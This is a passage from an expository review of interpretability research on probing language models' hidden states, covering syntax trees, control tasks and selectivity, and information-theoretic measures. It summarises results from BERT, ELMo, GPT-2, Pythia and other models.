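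The polar probe matched the structural probe's edge accuracy. When edges also needed the correct label and direction to count, it scored 70.2 percent on the 24-layer BERT, 62.9 on Llama 2 and 60.6 on Mistral. BERT is about twenty times smaller than the other two, but unlike theirs, its hidden state for "dogs" can include information from a later word such as "bark".

### Watching the tree form

A tree that is complete in layer 16 might have formed in several ways. The network could link words within phrases first and then join the phrases to the verb, or do the reverse. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested which order occurs by combining the structural probe with the expected layer, the measure that Tenney, Das and Pavlick had used on BERT. They calculated the expected layer from the gains in edge accuracy between layers.

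In "The concert caused a major stir", the large-scale structure is the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir", and the small-scale structure is the links inside "The concert" and "a major stir". The researchers computed a separate expected layer for each, using 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In both sizes of BERT, the small-scale structure emerged in earlier layers than the links to the verb. In GPT-2, which generates text from left to right, both emerged at about the same depth.

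The order in BERT may partly reflect distance, since links to the verb often span more words than links inside a phrase. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues found in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) that deeper layers recovered long links better. The expected layer can also be late merely because gains are spread over many layers, a problem Niu and colleagues noted in its earlier use.

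Someya and colleagues also looked for a connection with number agreement, using sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". When BERT preferred the wrong verb form, the links to the verb had formed unusually early in the 12-layer model and unusually late in the 24-layer model. They inferred that there is a best time for these links to form. The evidence is weak, because the 12-layer model failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentences and the 24-layer model on 17, and the two patterns point in opposite directions.

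### Which links the probe misses

Average edge accuracy combines links that are very easy to recover with links that are very hard. Vigneaux and colleagues measured 42 types of link separately in five models. The probes did best on fixed combinations of function words and on links such as the one between "was" and "built" in "was built". They did worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "The cookies burned because I forgot them".

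Three properties accounted for 74 percent of the variation between link types in BERT. Types that usually span many words had lower accuracy. At the same average distance, types with more varied distances had higher accuracy, probably because they include more short links. The remaining property was the diversity of the heads, measured by

H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z_xy p(y)

where p(x) is the share of the type's heads that are the word x, and Z_xy is the similarity of words x and y, from 0 to 1. If a type has two equally common heads, H is 0 when they are interchangeable and 1 when they have nothing in common. Each additional unit of H lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. A fully abstract code for syntax would not depend on which words fill a role, and Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect as a limit on abstraction in the models. It could also come from the probe, which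 has to fit every type of link with one matrix.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested the structural and polar probes on 80,000 sentences built from templates. When adverbs put the subject and verb three words apart, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy on the link between them fell by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns. This problem was milder with BERT than with the left-to-right models.

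The polar probe's errors differ from those that language models make when choosing a verb. Attractors make a wrong verb form more likely, but the probe did worse when the noun next to the verb had the same number as the subject, presumably because that noun also looked like a possible subject. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes may fail because most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which could teach the probe to favour such links. The model may also encode trees in a non-linear form, or not encode them fully.

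*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the original work, had given a more encouraging example. In four sentences with increasing numbers of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, the probe on BERT kept the subject and verb close together in the trees, although other links were wrong. Hewitt presented the sentences as an illustration and left a systematic study to others.

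### Trees for nonsense sentences

A probe might also use meaning to guess which words are linked. In "The dogs near the fence bark", it could link "bark" to "dogs" because fences don't bark. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removes such clues by testing probes on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". It replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that have the same grammatical form, and keeps the function words. The sentence about the dogs might become "The povs near the smaff prool", which has the same tree.

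The structural probe and the perceptron probe were trained on representations of ordinary sentences from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested on both ordinary and nonsense sentences. The perceptron probe computes distances in the same way as the structural probe, but it is trained to make the minimum spanning tree match the syntax tree. Its edge accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences, but BERT still beat the strongest baseline that used word vectors without context by 20.4 points.

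The structural probe's score is the correlation between true and predicted distances. One baseline ignores the words and always gives the most typical tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

The drop shows that the probes benefit from something besides sentence structure, but it doesn't show that the models lack syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell explicitly declined to draw that conclusion, because the probes weren't trained on nonsense sentences and may have failed for that reason. The models also have to build invented words from fragments of other words, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar spelling rather than missing meaning.

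Later tests by Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probes did about equally well on predictable and unpredictable words. This is compatible with the earlier result on invented words, because an unpredictable word still has a meaning and a familiar part of speech, while an invented one has neither.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also objected that trees without labels or directions are a very reduced form of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 labels of Universal Dependencies raises the number to more than a billion. The polar probe's later results on labelled trees partly address this objection, but not the one about meaning.

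### Do models with better trees have better grammar?

If language models rely on the trees that probes find, models whose probed trees are more accurate might also be better at grammar. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters, including models from the GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5 families. They measured grammatical ability by how often a model gave the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair the higher probability, across all 67 sets of 1,000 pairs.

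They trained three syntax probes on each model: the structural probe, the orthogonal probe and a head-word probe, which predicts each word's head and therefore the direction of each edge. They subtracted the initial word vectors from the hidden states to reduce the influence of word meaning. They then used newspaper sentences to choose the best layer, and applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

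A correlation could still arise because some models have better hidden states, which would improve both tree recovery and grammar scores. The researchers therefore added a control probe with a task unrelated to syntax. It predicted the distance between the static vectors of two words with the same part of speech, using vectors from GloVe, an older set of word vectors. If this probe's performance predicted grammar scores as well as the syntax probes' performance did, trees would not explain the correlation.

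For each probe, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains after a correction for chance. This correction can push the value slightly below zero. The p-values are in brackets, and those for individual kinds of grammar are corrected for testing 13 kinds.

| BLiMP sentences | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe | Head-word probe |
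|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.049 (0.117) | 0.035 (0.157) | −0.033 (0.998) |
| Reflexives ("themselves" or "itself") | 0.268 (0.019) | 0.364 (0.002) | 0.005 (1.0) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.007 (1.0) | 0.014 (1.0) | 0.041 (1.0) |
| Filler-gap ("what the dog chased") | −0.033 (1.0) | −0.027 (1.0) | −0.028 (1.0) |

No syntax probe significantly predicted overall accuracy. When accuracy was broken down by kind of grammar, the syntax probes had a significant result only for reflexives, which Agarwal and colleagues suspect is a coincidence. Their control probe, which has nothing to do with syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, with an adjusted R² of 0.299.

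The researchers then looked at single edges that should matter for a model's choice between two sentences. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the plural subject "prints" requires a plural verb, so the critical edge joins it to "aggravate". They chose four difficult sets of sentence pairs, two on agreement and two on filler-gap constructions. For each pair, they recorded whether the structural probe recovered the critical edge and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40 to 60 percent of cases for most models.

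This looks like no relationship, but the match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often each outcome occurs. If a model prefers the good sentence in 90 percent of pairs and the probe recovers the edge in 50 percent, the match rate must lie between 40 and 60 percent, however the two are related. Even if the model used the edge every time, a probe that often missed it would produce a low match rate.

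Agarwal and colleagues also compared whole trees within each model. If the model relied on the tree, edge accuracy should be higher for the pairs it got right than for the pairs it got wrong. This difference was statistically significant for at least five of the 32 models in only 8 of the 67 sets.

### From many models to one

The overall result does not rule out a modest relationship. An adjusted R² of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the usual level. The models are not fully independent either, since four are sizes of GPT-2 and four are sizes of T5. But the estimated difference on BLiMP is only 1.3 points for every ten points of edge accuracy, so edge accuracy is a poor way to rank models by their grammar.

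A comparison across models is weaker evidence of what happens inside any one of them. Two models could both use trees to choose the right verb, but one might store them in a form that a linear probe can read and the other in a non-linear form. Their BLiMP scores would be the same, but their edge accuracies would be very different. A set of such models would show no correlation between the two scores, even though every model relied on trees. A strong correlation would not have shown that the models relied on trees either, because better hidden states could have raised both scores.

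A more direct test is to edit the tree inside a single model. "I saw the man with the telescope" has one tree in which the telescope belongs to the seeing and another in which it belongs to the man. A researcher can change the hidden states until the structural probe gives the other tree, then run the remaining layers and see whether the model's predictions change to fit. To bring two words closer together in the tree, the edit subtracts a small multiple of

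BᵀB(h_i − h_j)

from h_i and adds it to h_j. This changes only the directions that B responds to.

Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy published experiments of this kind in 2021. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the edits could change a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects were not consistent across models or probes. In 2022, Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues intervened on the hidden states of GPT-2 while it generated text. Agarwal and colleagues made no such edits, so their null result does not contradict these findings. Vigneaux and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it remains unproven that models use the encoding of syntax that structural probes detect.

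## Has the probe found the property or learned it?

A probe is a trained model, so part of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from anything the network has computed. Suppose a hidden state records only which word the network has just read. The state contains no grammatical information, but a probe with thousands of labelled examples can learn that the state for "dogs" goes with "noun" and the state for "the" with "determiner". The probe will then label most words in new sentences correctly, because most of them also appeared in its training examples.

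Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the hidden states preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. In the extreme case, the probe would be a complete parser that needs only the words. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

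### Probing a network that nobody has trained

One check is the untrained baseline, where any accuracy must come from the input, the network's architecture and the probe. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) applied it to two-layer bidirectional LSTMs with random weights, including random word vectors. They compared these with LSTMs trained on four tasks, of which language modelling gave the best results.

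Their probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. The table shows its part-of-speech accuracy on the better layer of each network, with different amounts of training data for the probe. The second column gives the accuracy of a lookup table that assigns each word its most common tag.

| Probe's training data | Lookup table | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
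| 10 percent | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1 percent | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, the untrained LSTM came within about three points of the trained one on part-of-speech tagging, which surprised Zhang and Bowman. The gap was larger for supertags, 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the phrases around it. There the untrained network scored 85.4 percent and the trained one 93.1 percent. With 1 percent of the data, the untrained network fell below the lookup table on both tasks, while the trained one lost only two points on part of speech.

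Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of words. An untrained LSTM mixes the vectors of neighbouring words in a random but fixed way, so its hidden states still carry traces of each word. A probe can use these traces to learn that "run" is a noun when "a" comes before it, but only if it has seen enough combinations in training.

To test this explanation, they trained probes to identify, from a hidden state, the word a fixed number of positions away, choosing among about 1,000 words. Probes on the untrained LSTMs were more accurate than probes on any trained one, so the trained networks' advantage on part of speech can't come from a better record of the neighbouring words.

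The probe's own contribution is clearest with the word vectors alone. Random vectors contain no grammar, but the probe still reached about 90 percent on them when it had all the data. This matched the lookup table and was almost as good as the result on trained word vectors.

Belinkov and colleagues suggested that translation LSTMs represent more about meaning in higher layers, partly because probes predicted parts of speech better from the first layer. The untrained networks also cast doubt on this suggestion. The first layer of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs had the same advantage (93.7 percent against 90.5), although neither layer can have specialised in anything without training.

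An untrained baseline shows how accurate a probe can be without the network's training, but not how the probe reaches its accuracy on the trained network. The probe might still be memorising words there, reading a representation of grammar, or doing some of both.

### Labels that a probe can only memorise

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure memorisation on the trained network itself. A control task has the same inputs and the same set of labels as the real task, but its labels have nothing to do with language. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, a researcher builds one as follows:

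1. List every word type in the corpus. A type is a distinct word, such as "keys", and each of its occurrences is a token.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, independently of the others. Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to their real frequency, so that common tags stayed common.
3. Give every token the tag of its type, in both the training and the test sentences.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on these labels, using the same hidden states, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

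Suppose "keys" is randomly assigned the tag "adjective". It keeps that tag both in "The keys open the door", where it is a noun, and in "She keys in the code", where it is a verb. Grammar doesn't predict such labels, so the probe has to identify the word from its hidden state and remember its tag. The best possible accuracy is the share of test tokens whose type also occurs in the training data, plus the share whose type is new but whose tag the probe guesses correctly.

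For dependency edges, the real task is to predict the position of each word's head. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. These rules work in sentences of any length, whereas a fixed position such as 12 would not exist in shorter ones. In "The dogs near the fence bark", the head of "dogs" is "bark", so the real label is 6. If "dogs" is assigned the first-word rule, its control label is 1 in every sentence.

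Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random labels must stay fixed for each word type. If every token received its own random label, nothing the probe memorised in training would help on the test data, and even a very powerful probe would do no better than guessing. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) used per-token random labels, with four classes, on models that forecast numerical data. The control probes stayed at about 25 percent in every layer. Such labels show the level of chance but do not measure a probe's capacity to memorise.

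### Linear and MLP probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on the first LSTM layer of ELMo. For parts of speech, they compared a linear probe with MLPs that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, the simplest probe was bilinear. It scores word j as the head of word i by

h_jᵀ A h_i

where A is a matrix of learned weights, so the score depends on both words together. The table shows percentages for the default settings, followed by selectivity under two other conditions. Dropout randomly sets some of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training. In the last column, Hewitt and Liang chose other constraints by hand to make each probe both accurate and selective.

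| Task and probe | Real | Control | Selectivity | With dropout | With chosen constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one-layer MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, two-layer MLP | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Edges, one-layer MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
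| Edges, two-layer MLP | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

(The running text of the paper gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's selectivity without dropout, but its table of results assigns that figure to the version with dropout.)

In part-of-speech tagging, replacing the linear probe with a one-layer MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The MLP could assign arbitrary tags to words almost as well as real ones. Its small gain on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity, and is weak evidence about ELMo.

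The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Its control accuracy of 71.2 percent is possible partly because common words make up much of any text, so a probe that has learned their tags is right most of the time.

A probe with low selectivity can still do more than memorise a tag for each word. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table reached only 89.9 percent on the same newspaper corpus, so the MLP must have used some context to reach 97.3. It is unclear whether ELMo had already computed the part of speech from context, or whether the probe computed it from information about the neighbouring words in ELMo's vectors.

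Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the corpus treats it as part of a singular name. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. The hidden state may contain separate signals that a word looks plural and that it is a name, which the MLP combines into a new category. If so, the MLP learned a distinction that ELMo does not make.

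### Making a probe more selective

The most effective constraint for parts of speech was to make the probe very small. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer MLP's accuracy on the real task barely changed, from 97.3 to 97.2 percent, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8 to 80.6. For the linear probe, the equivalent is to limit the rank of its weight matrix. The researcher writes the matrix as a product of two smaller ones,

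A = L R

where R reduces the hidden state to 10 numbers and L computes the 45 tag scores from them. Ten numbers are enough to tell the tags apart, but they leave much less room for arbitrary facts about thousands of words.

Training on fewer sentences also helped with parts of speech, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of random labels. But on dependency edges, it reduced accuracy on the real task too much. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, was more useful there. Each method worked only within a narrow range of settings, so finding a selective MLP took some tuning.

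Dropout was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it slightly reduced the selectivity of both MLPs on parts of speech. Researchers usually judge such methods by whether they narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but that gap doesn't reveal memorisation here, because a memorised word label works just as well on test sentences that contain the word. Dropout did help the bilinear probe, which had a selectivity of 16.7 with dropout and 7.9 with the constraint that Hewitt and Liang chose for it. They selected the constraints and reported the results on the same development data, so the figures in the last column may be slightly optimistic.

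Linear and bilinear probes remained the most selective after all these adjustments, but the two-layer MLP was still the most accurate for dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that a suitably constrained MLP can be a reasonable choice. Others argue for always using the most accurate probe, whatever its selectivity.

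### When accuracy and selectivity favour different layers

Several earlier studies found parts of speech easier to extract from ELMo's first LSTM layer than from its second, but the second layer has higher selectivity. The table gives results for the linear probe on three kinds of hidden state. The untrained LSTM in the first row received ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Hidden states | Real | Control | Selectivity |
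|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Real accuracy fell by 0.6 points from the first layer to the second, and control accuracy fell by 6.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, may give higher accuracy because the probe can more easily recognise the word and use it as a clue to the part of speech. The probe had less access to this clue on the second layer but was almost as accurate.

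The comparison with the untrained LSTM supports the same conclusion. The linear probe's control accuracy was about ten points lower on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained network, so the probe must have relied less on recognising words and more on something that ELMo had learned. Accuracy alone shows almost no gain from training. The linear probe scored 96.6 percent on the second layer and 96.3 on the untrained network, while an MLP probe scored 97.0 and 97.1.

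None of this establishes that the second layer represents parts of speech better. A layer can become more selective just by losing information about word identity, without representing grammar any better. Hewitt and Liang left the question open. For dependency edges, they found the second layer more selective than the first with an MLP, but slightly less selective with a bilinear probe (6.2 against 6.7). The paper nevertheless describes the pattern as consistent across all probes.

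### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, showed that the result of a control task depends on which network the hidden states come from, so it does not measure only the probe's capacity to memorise. They compared an MLP and a linear probe with a method they call prompting, which has no separate probe. Prompting adds a set of learned vectors to the start of GPT-2's input, and the frozen model then gives the label as its next token.

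They evaluated each method on part of speech with Hewitt and Liang's control task and, separately, with the real task on a copy of GPT-2 with all its weights reset to random values. They then combined the two checks by running the control task on the reset copy.

| Method | Real task, trained | Control task, trained | Selectivity | Real task, reset | Control task, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
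| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The two checks lead to opposite conclusions about how much prompting learns by itself. On the reset network, it scored barely above the 12.6 percent that comes from always choosing the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least. But it also had the lowest selectivity, which should mean that it learns the most.

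The last column explains the contradiction. With the same random labels and method, control accuracy fell from 69.6 to 45.7 percent for the MLP and from 74.5 to 7.7 percent for prompting when an untrained network replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a method can recognise words in the hidden states, as well as on how well it can memorise labels for them. Hewitt and Liang's figures fit this, since one kind of linear probe scored from 65.2 to 75.7 percent on the control task, depending on the hidden states.

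The two studies differ on the effect of training, though. Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM had the highest control accuracy of their three networks, while resetting GPT-2 greatly reduced its control accuracy. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the LSTM, whereas Li and colleagues also reset the word vectors and passed them through twelve random layers. A result from an untrained baseline is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which parts they randomised.

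Selectivity is therefore most reliable for comparing probes on the same hidden states, because the network's contribution to word recognition is then constant. It is less reliable for comparing layers or models, and there is no agreed threshold for a good value. Linear probes had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo in one study and 40.8 on GPT-2 in another, but the studies used different networks, corpora and tag sets, so the larger number is not evidence that GPT-2 represents parts of speech better.

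Researchers sometimes infer more from selectivity than it can support. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present it as a way to put probe accuracy in context, and interpret a high value as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. The control task tests for only one alternative explanation, that the probe has memorised labels for word types. A probe can also compute the property itself, for example by adding two numbers that the hidden state contains separately, and a word-type control would not detect this.

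### Controls for whole inputs

Random labels for word types work as a control because the same words occur in the training and test data. Whole sentences rarely recur, so memorizing random labels for the training sentences doesn't help a probe on the test sentences. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border from the vectors of their names. For the control, they shuffled the labels among the pairs. The probes scored 81 to 87 percent on the real task and about 50 percent (chance) on the control. The reported selectivity of 0.30 to 0.37 is therefore just the accuracy above chance.

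*Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual reasoning test a fixed random answer from A to D as a control, and reported selectivity above 25 points. This control has the same weakness if no question appears in both the training and the test data, because a probe of any capacity would then score about 25 percent on it.

A better control for a whole input starts from a specific shortcut the probe might take. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) did this for number agreement. It used Pythia-410M, a transformer whose developers published checkpoints from many stages of training. A linear probe used the hidden state at the last token before the verb to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The roughly 30,000 sentences came from the collection of Linzen and colleagues, and each contained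 one to four attractors.

The obvious shortcut is to use only the last token, so the control task gave each last token a fixed random label. The researchers also built a lookup table that predicts the verb's number from the last token. It was right 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent for always guessing "plural". The table probably did better because the sentences were chosen to contain attractors. When the last token is a singular noun such as "cabinet", it is often an attractor, in which case the subject is plural.

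The probe reached about 93 percent after roughly 1,000 steps of Pythia's training, clearly above the lookup table. The lookup table is a more informative check here than control accuracy, because it shows how much of the real task a probe could solve by memorising, while control accuracy shows only how well the probe can memorise.

Selectivity rose most steeply around step 297 of 143,000. The model's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement pairs rose most steeply later, between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Grammatical number therefore seems to have become extractable before the model became good at choosing the right verb form. These times are approximate because the step count roughly doubles from one published checkpoint to the next.

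Wang and colleagues also measured selectivity for 12 other properties in Pythia-410M and a larger model, Pythia-1B. Control accuracy changed little over training, so for many properties, including part of speech, the selectivity curve was almost the accuracy curve moved downwards. Two results show how misleading the absolute value can be:

- Selectivity was negative throughout training for a word's depth in the syntax tree and for its distance from its head. These properties depend on the rest of the sentence, while the control labels depend only on the word, which is easier to extract. Selectivity for both still rose steadily as the model learned.
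- For some statistics about word sequences, selectivity was above 1, although a perfect score on the real task is 1. The sequences in the training and test data did not overlap, so the control probe did worse than predicting the average, and subtracting its negative score raised the result.

### Controls for position in a chain of reasoning

Word identity is not the main concern when the property changes from one step of a text to the next. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They copied the hidden state at each token of this reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" otherwise. For each of 25 tasks, a separate linear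 probe learned to predict this label from the hidden state.

States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating only a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. In the origin control, all states at the same position share one random label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's true success rate but removes the link between labels and particular questions.

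They measured performance by AUC, where 0.50 is chance, so selectivity here is the real probe's AUC minus the control probe's, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Real probe | Origin selectivity | Within-position selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The within-position control probes had an AUC of 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, so position accounts for little of the real probes' success. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes but varied widely. For Qwen on questions about causes, it was 0.042, and the real probe was barely above chance.

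*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control for small models that track a changing state through a sequence. It gave each sequence the complete list of labels from another sequence, which also preserved how often each label occurs at each position. The control probes did no better than guessing from position, while the probes trained on the true labels scored between 0.94 and 1.00.

These controls are strong evidence against a shortcut based on position, but they don't exclude other shortcuts. In the reasoning experiment, some questions may be easier than others, so more of their states recover the answer. A probe that recognised easy questions would do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, so its within-position selectivity would be high. To rule this out, the researchers could also shuffle labels within each question, which would preserve the question's success rate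 but remove the link to particular states.

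## How should one measure what a probe extracts?

Selectivity penalises a probe for being good at memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) rejected this penalty and argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. Its reasoning implies that we can learn nothing about a network from the amount of information in its hidden states. Several other measures therefore capture how easily a probe can extract the information rather than how much of it there is.

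### Mutual information and the case for bigger probes

Let T be the property, such as the subject's number, and R the hidden state. Information theory measures the uncertainty about T by its entropy, in bits:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If singular and plural are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

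I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly, because it depends on the true probability p(t|r) of each label given each hidden state. A probe supplies its own probabilities q(t|r) instead. Its cross-entropy, H_q(T|R), is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) over the correct labels, which is the usual training loss expressed in bits. Since −log₂ q equals −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), taking averages gives

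H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never lower than H(T|R), and

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Suppose that H(T) is 1 bit and a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.25 bits. The hidden states then carry at least 0.75 bits of information about number. If a larger probe gets the cross-entropy down to 0.15 bits, they must carry at least 0.85 bits. The smaller probe's bound is also correct, but looser. The cross-entropy has to come from held-out data, since a probe that has memorised its training labels can have almost no loss on them.

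Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the hidden states encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this "a false dichotomy". No probe can get its expected loss below H(T|R), the entropy of the labels given the hidden states, so learning the task well means using the information that the hidden states contain. They also saw no reason to count memorisation against a probe, since learning words is a large part of learning a language.

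### How much does the context add?

Most of those 0.75 bits might come from the word itself. To allow for this, Pimentel and colleagues introduced control functions. A control function c discards part of the information in a hidden state, in their experiments everything except which word it belongs to. The gain is what the hidden state adds to the remainder:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

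Researchers estimate this gain by training a second probe on word vectors without context and subtracting the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. If the word-identity probe in the example scores 0.40 bits, the estimated gain is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 bits. Unlike the 0.75 bits, this is not a guaranteed minimum, because each cross-entropy exceeds the true conditional entropy by an unknown amount. If the true conditional entropies were 0.30 and 0.22, the gain would be only 0.08 bits.

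Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. Their main baseline was fastText, a set of static word vectors. The table shows their estimates for three of the languages, in bits.

| Property and language | Total entropy | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Estimated gain |
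|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Dependency label, Korean | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

BERT beat the baseline on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It beat the baseline on dependency labels in all eleven, but Pimentel and colleagues reported that it held at most 12 percent more information. That figure is the English gain divided by the total entropy. The same gain is more than half of the 1.00 bit of uncertainty that fastText had left.

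The negative gain for Turkish is impossible in theory, because the hidden state also identifies the word, so the probe on BERT must have been further from its optimum than the probe on fastText. A second baseline, which gave every word its own arbitrary code (a "one-hot" vector), left 0.64 bits of uncertainty about English parts of speech, compared with 0.39 for fastText. With perfect probes the two figures would be equal, because both kinds of vector identify the word and nothing else. The estimates therefore already depend on how easy the vectors are to learn from.

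### No more information than the sentence

A network computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, so by the data processing inequality they cannot contain more information about the property than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues added the assumption that no two hidden states are ever exactly the same, whether they come from different sentences or from different positions in one sentence. This is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Under this assumption, the hidden state identifies the sentence, and someone with unlimited computing power could recover it. Nothing has been lost, so

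I(T;R) = I(T;S)

where S is the sentence. The right-hand side doesn't mention the network. With perfect probes, the gain over word identity would measure how much context helps to determine a word's part of speech in, say, English, and it would be the same for every network that satisfies the assumption. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that looking for syntax in hidden states is "nonsensical" if the aim is to estimate mutual information.

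For one large class of models, uniqueness is now a theorem. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers that read from left to right almost surely give different prompts different hidden states at the last token. A function with this property is called injective. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any two prompts and treat the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the network's weights. Each component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so the distance is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in it.
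2. Show that the distance isn't zero everywhere. One suitable choice of weights is enough, such as an attention head that concentrates on the first word where the prompts differ.
3. Show that training preserves the result. A step of gradient descent can bend and stretch the space of possible weights, but it can't squash a region with volume into one of these thin sets.

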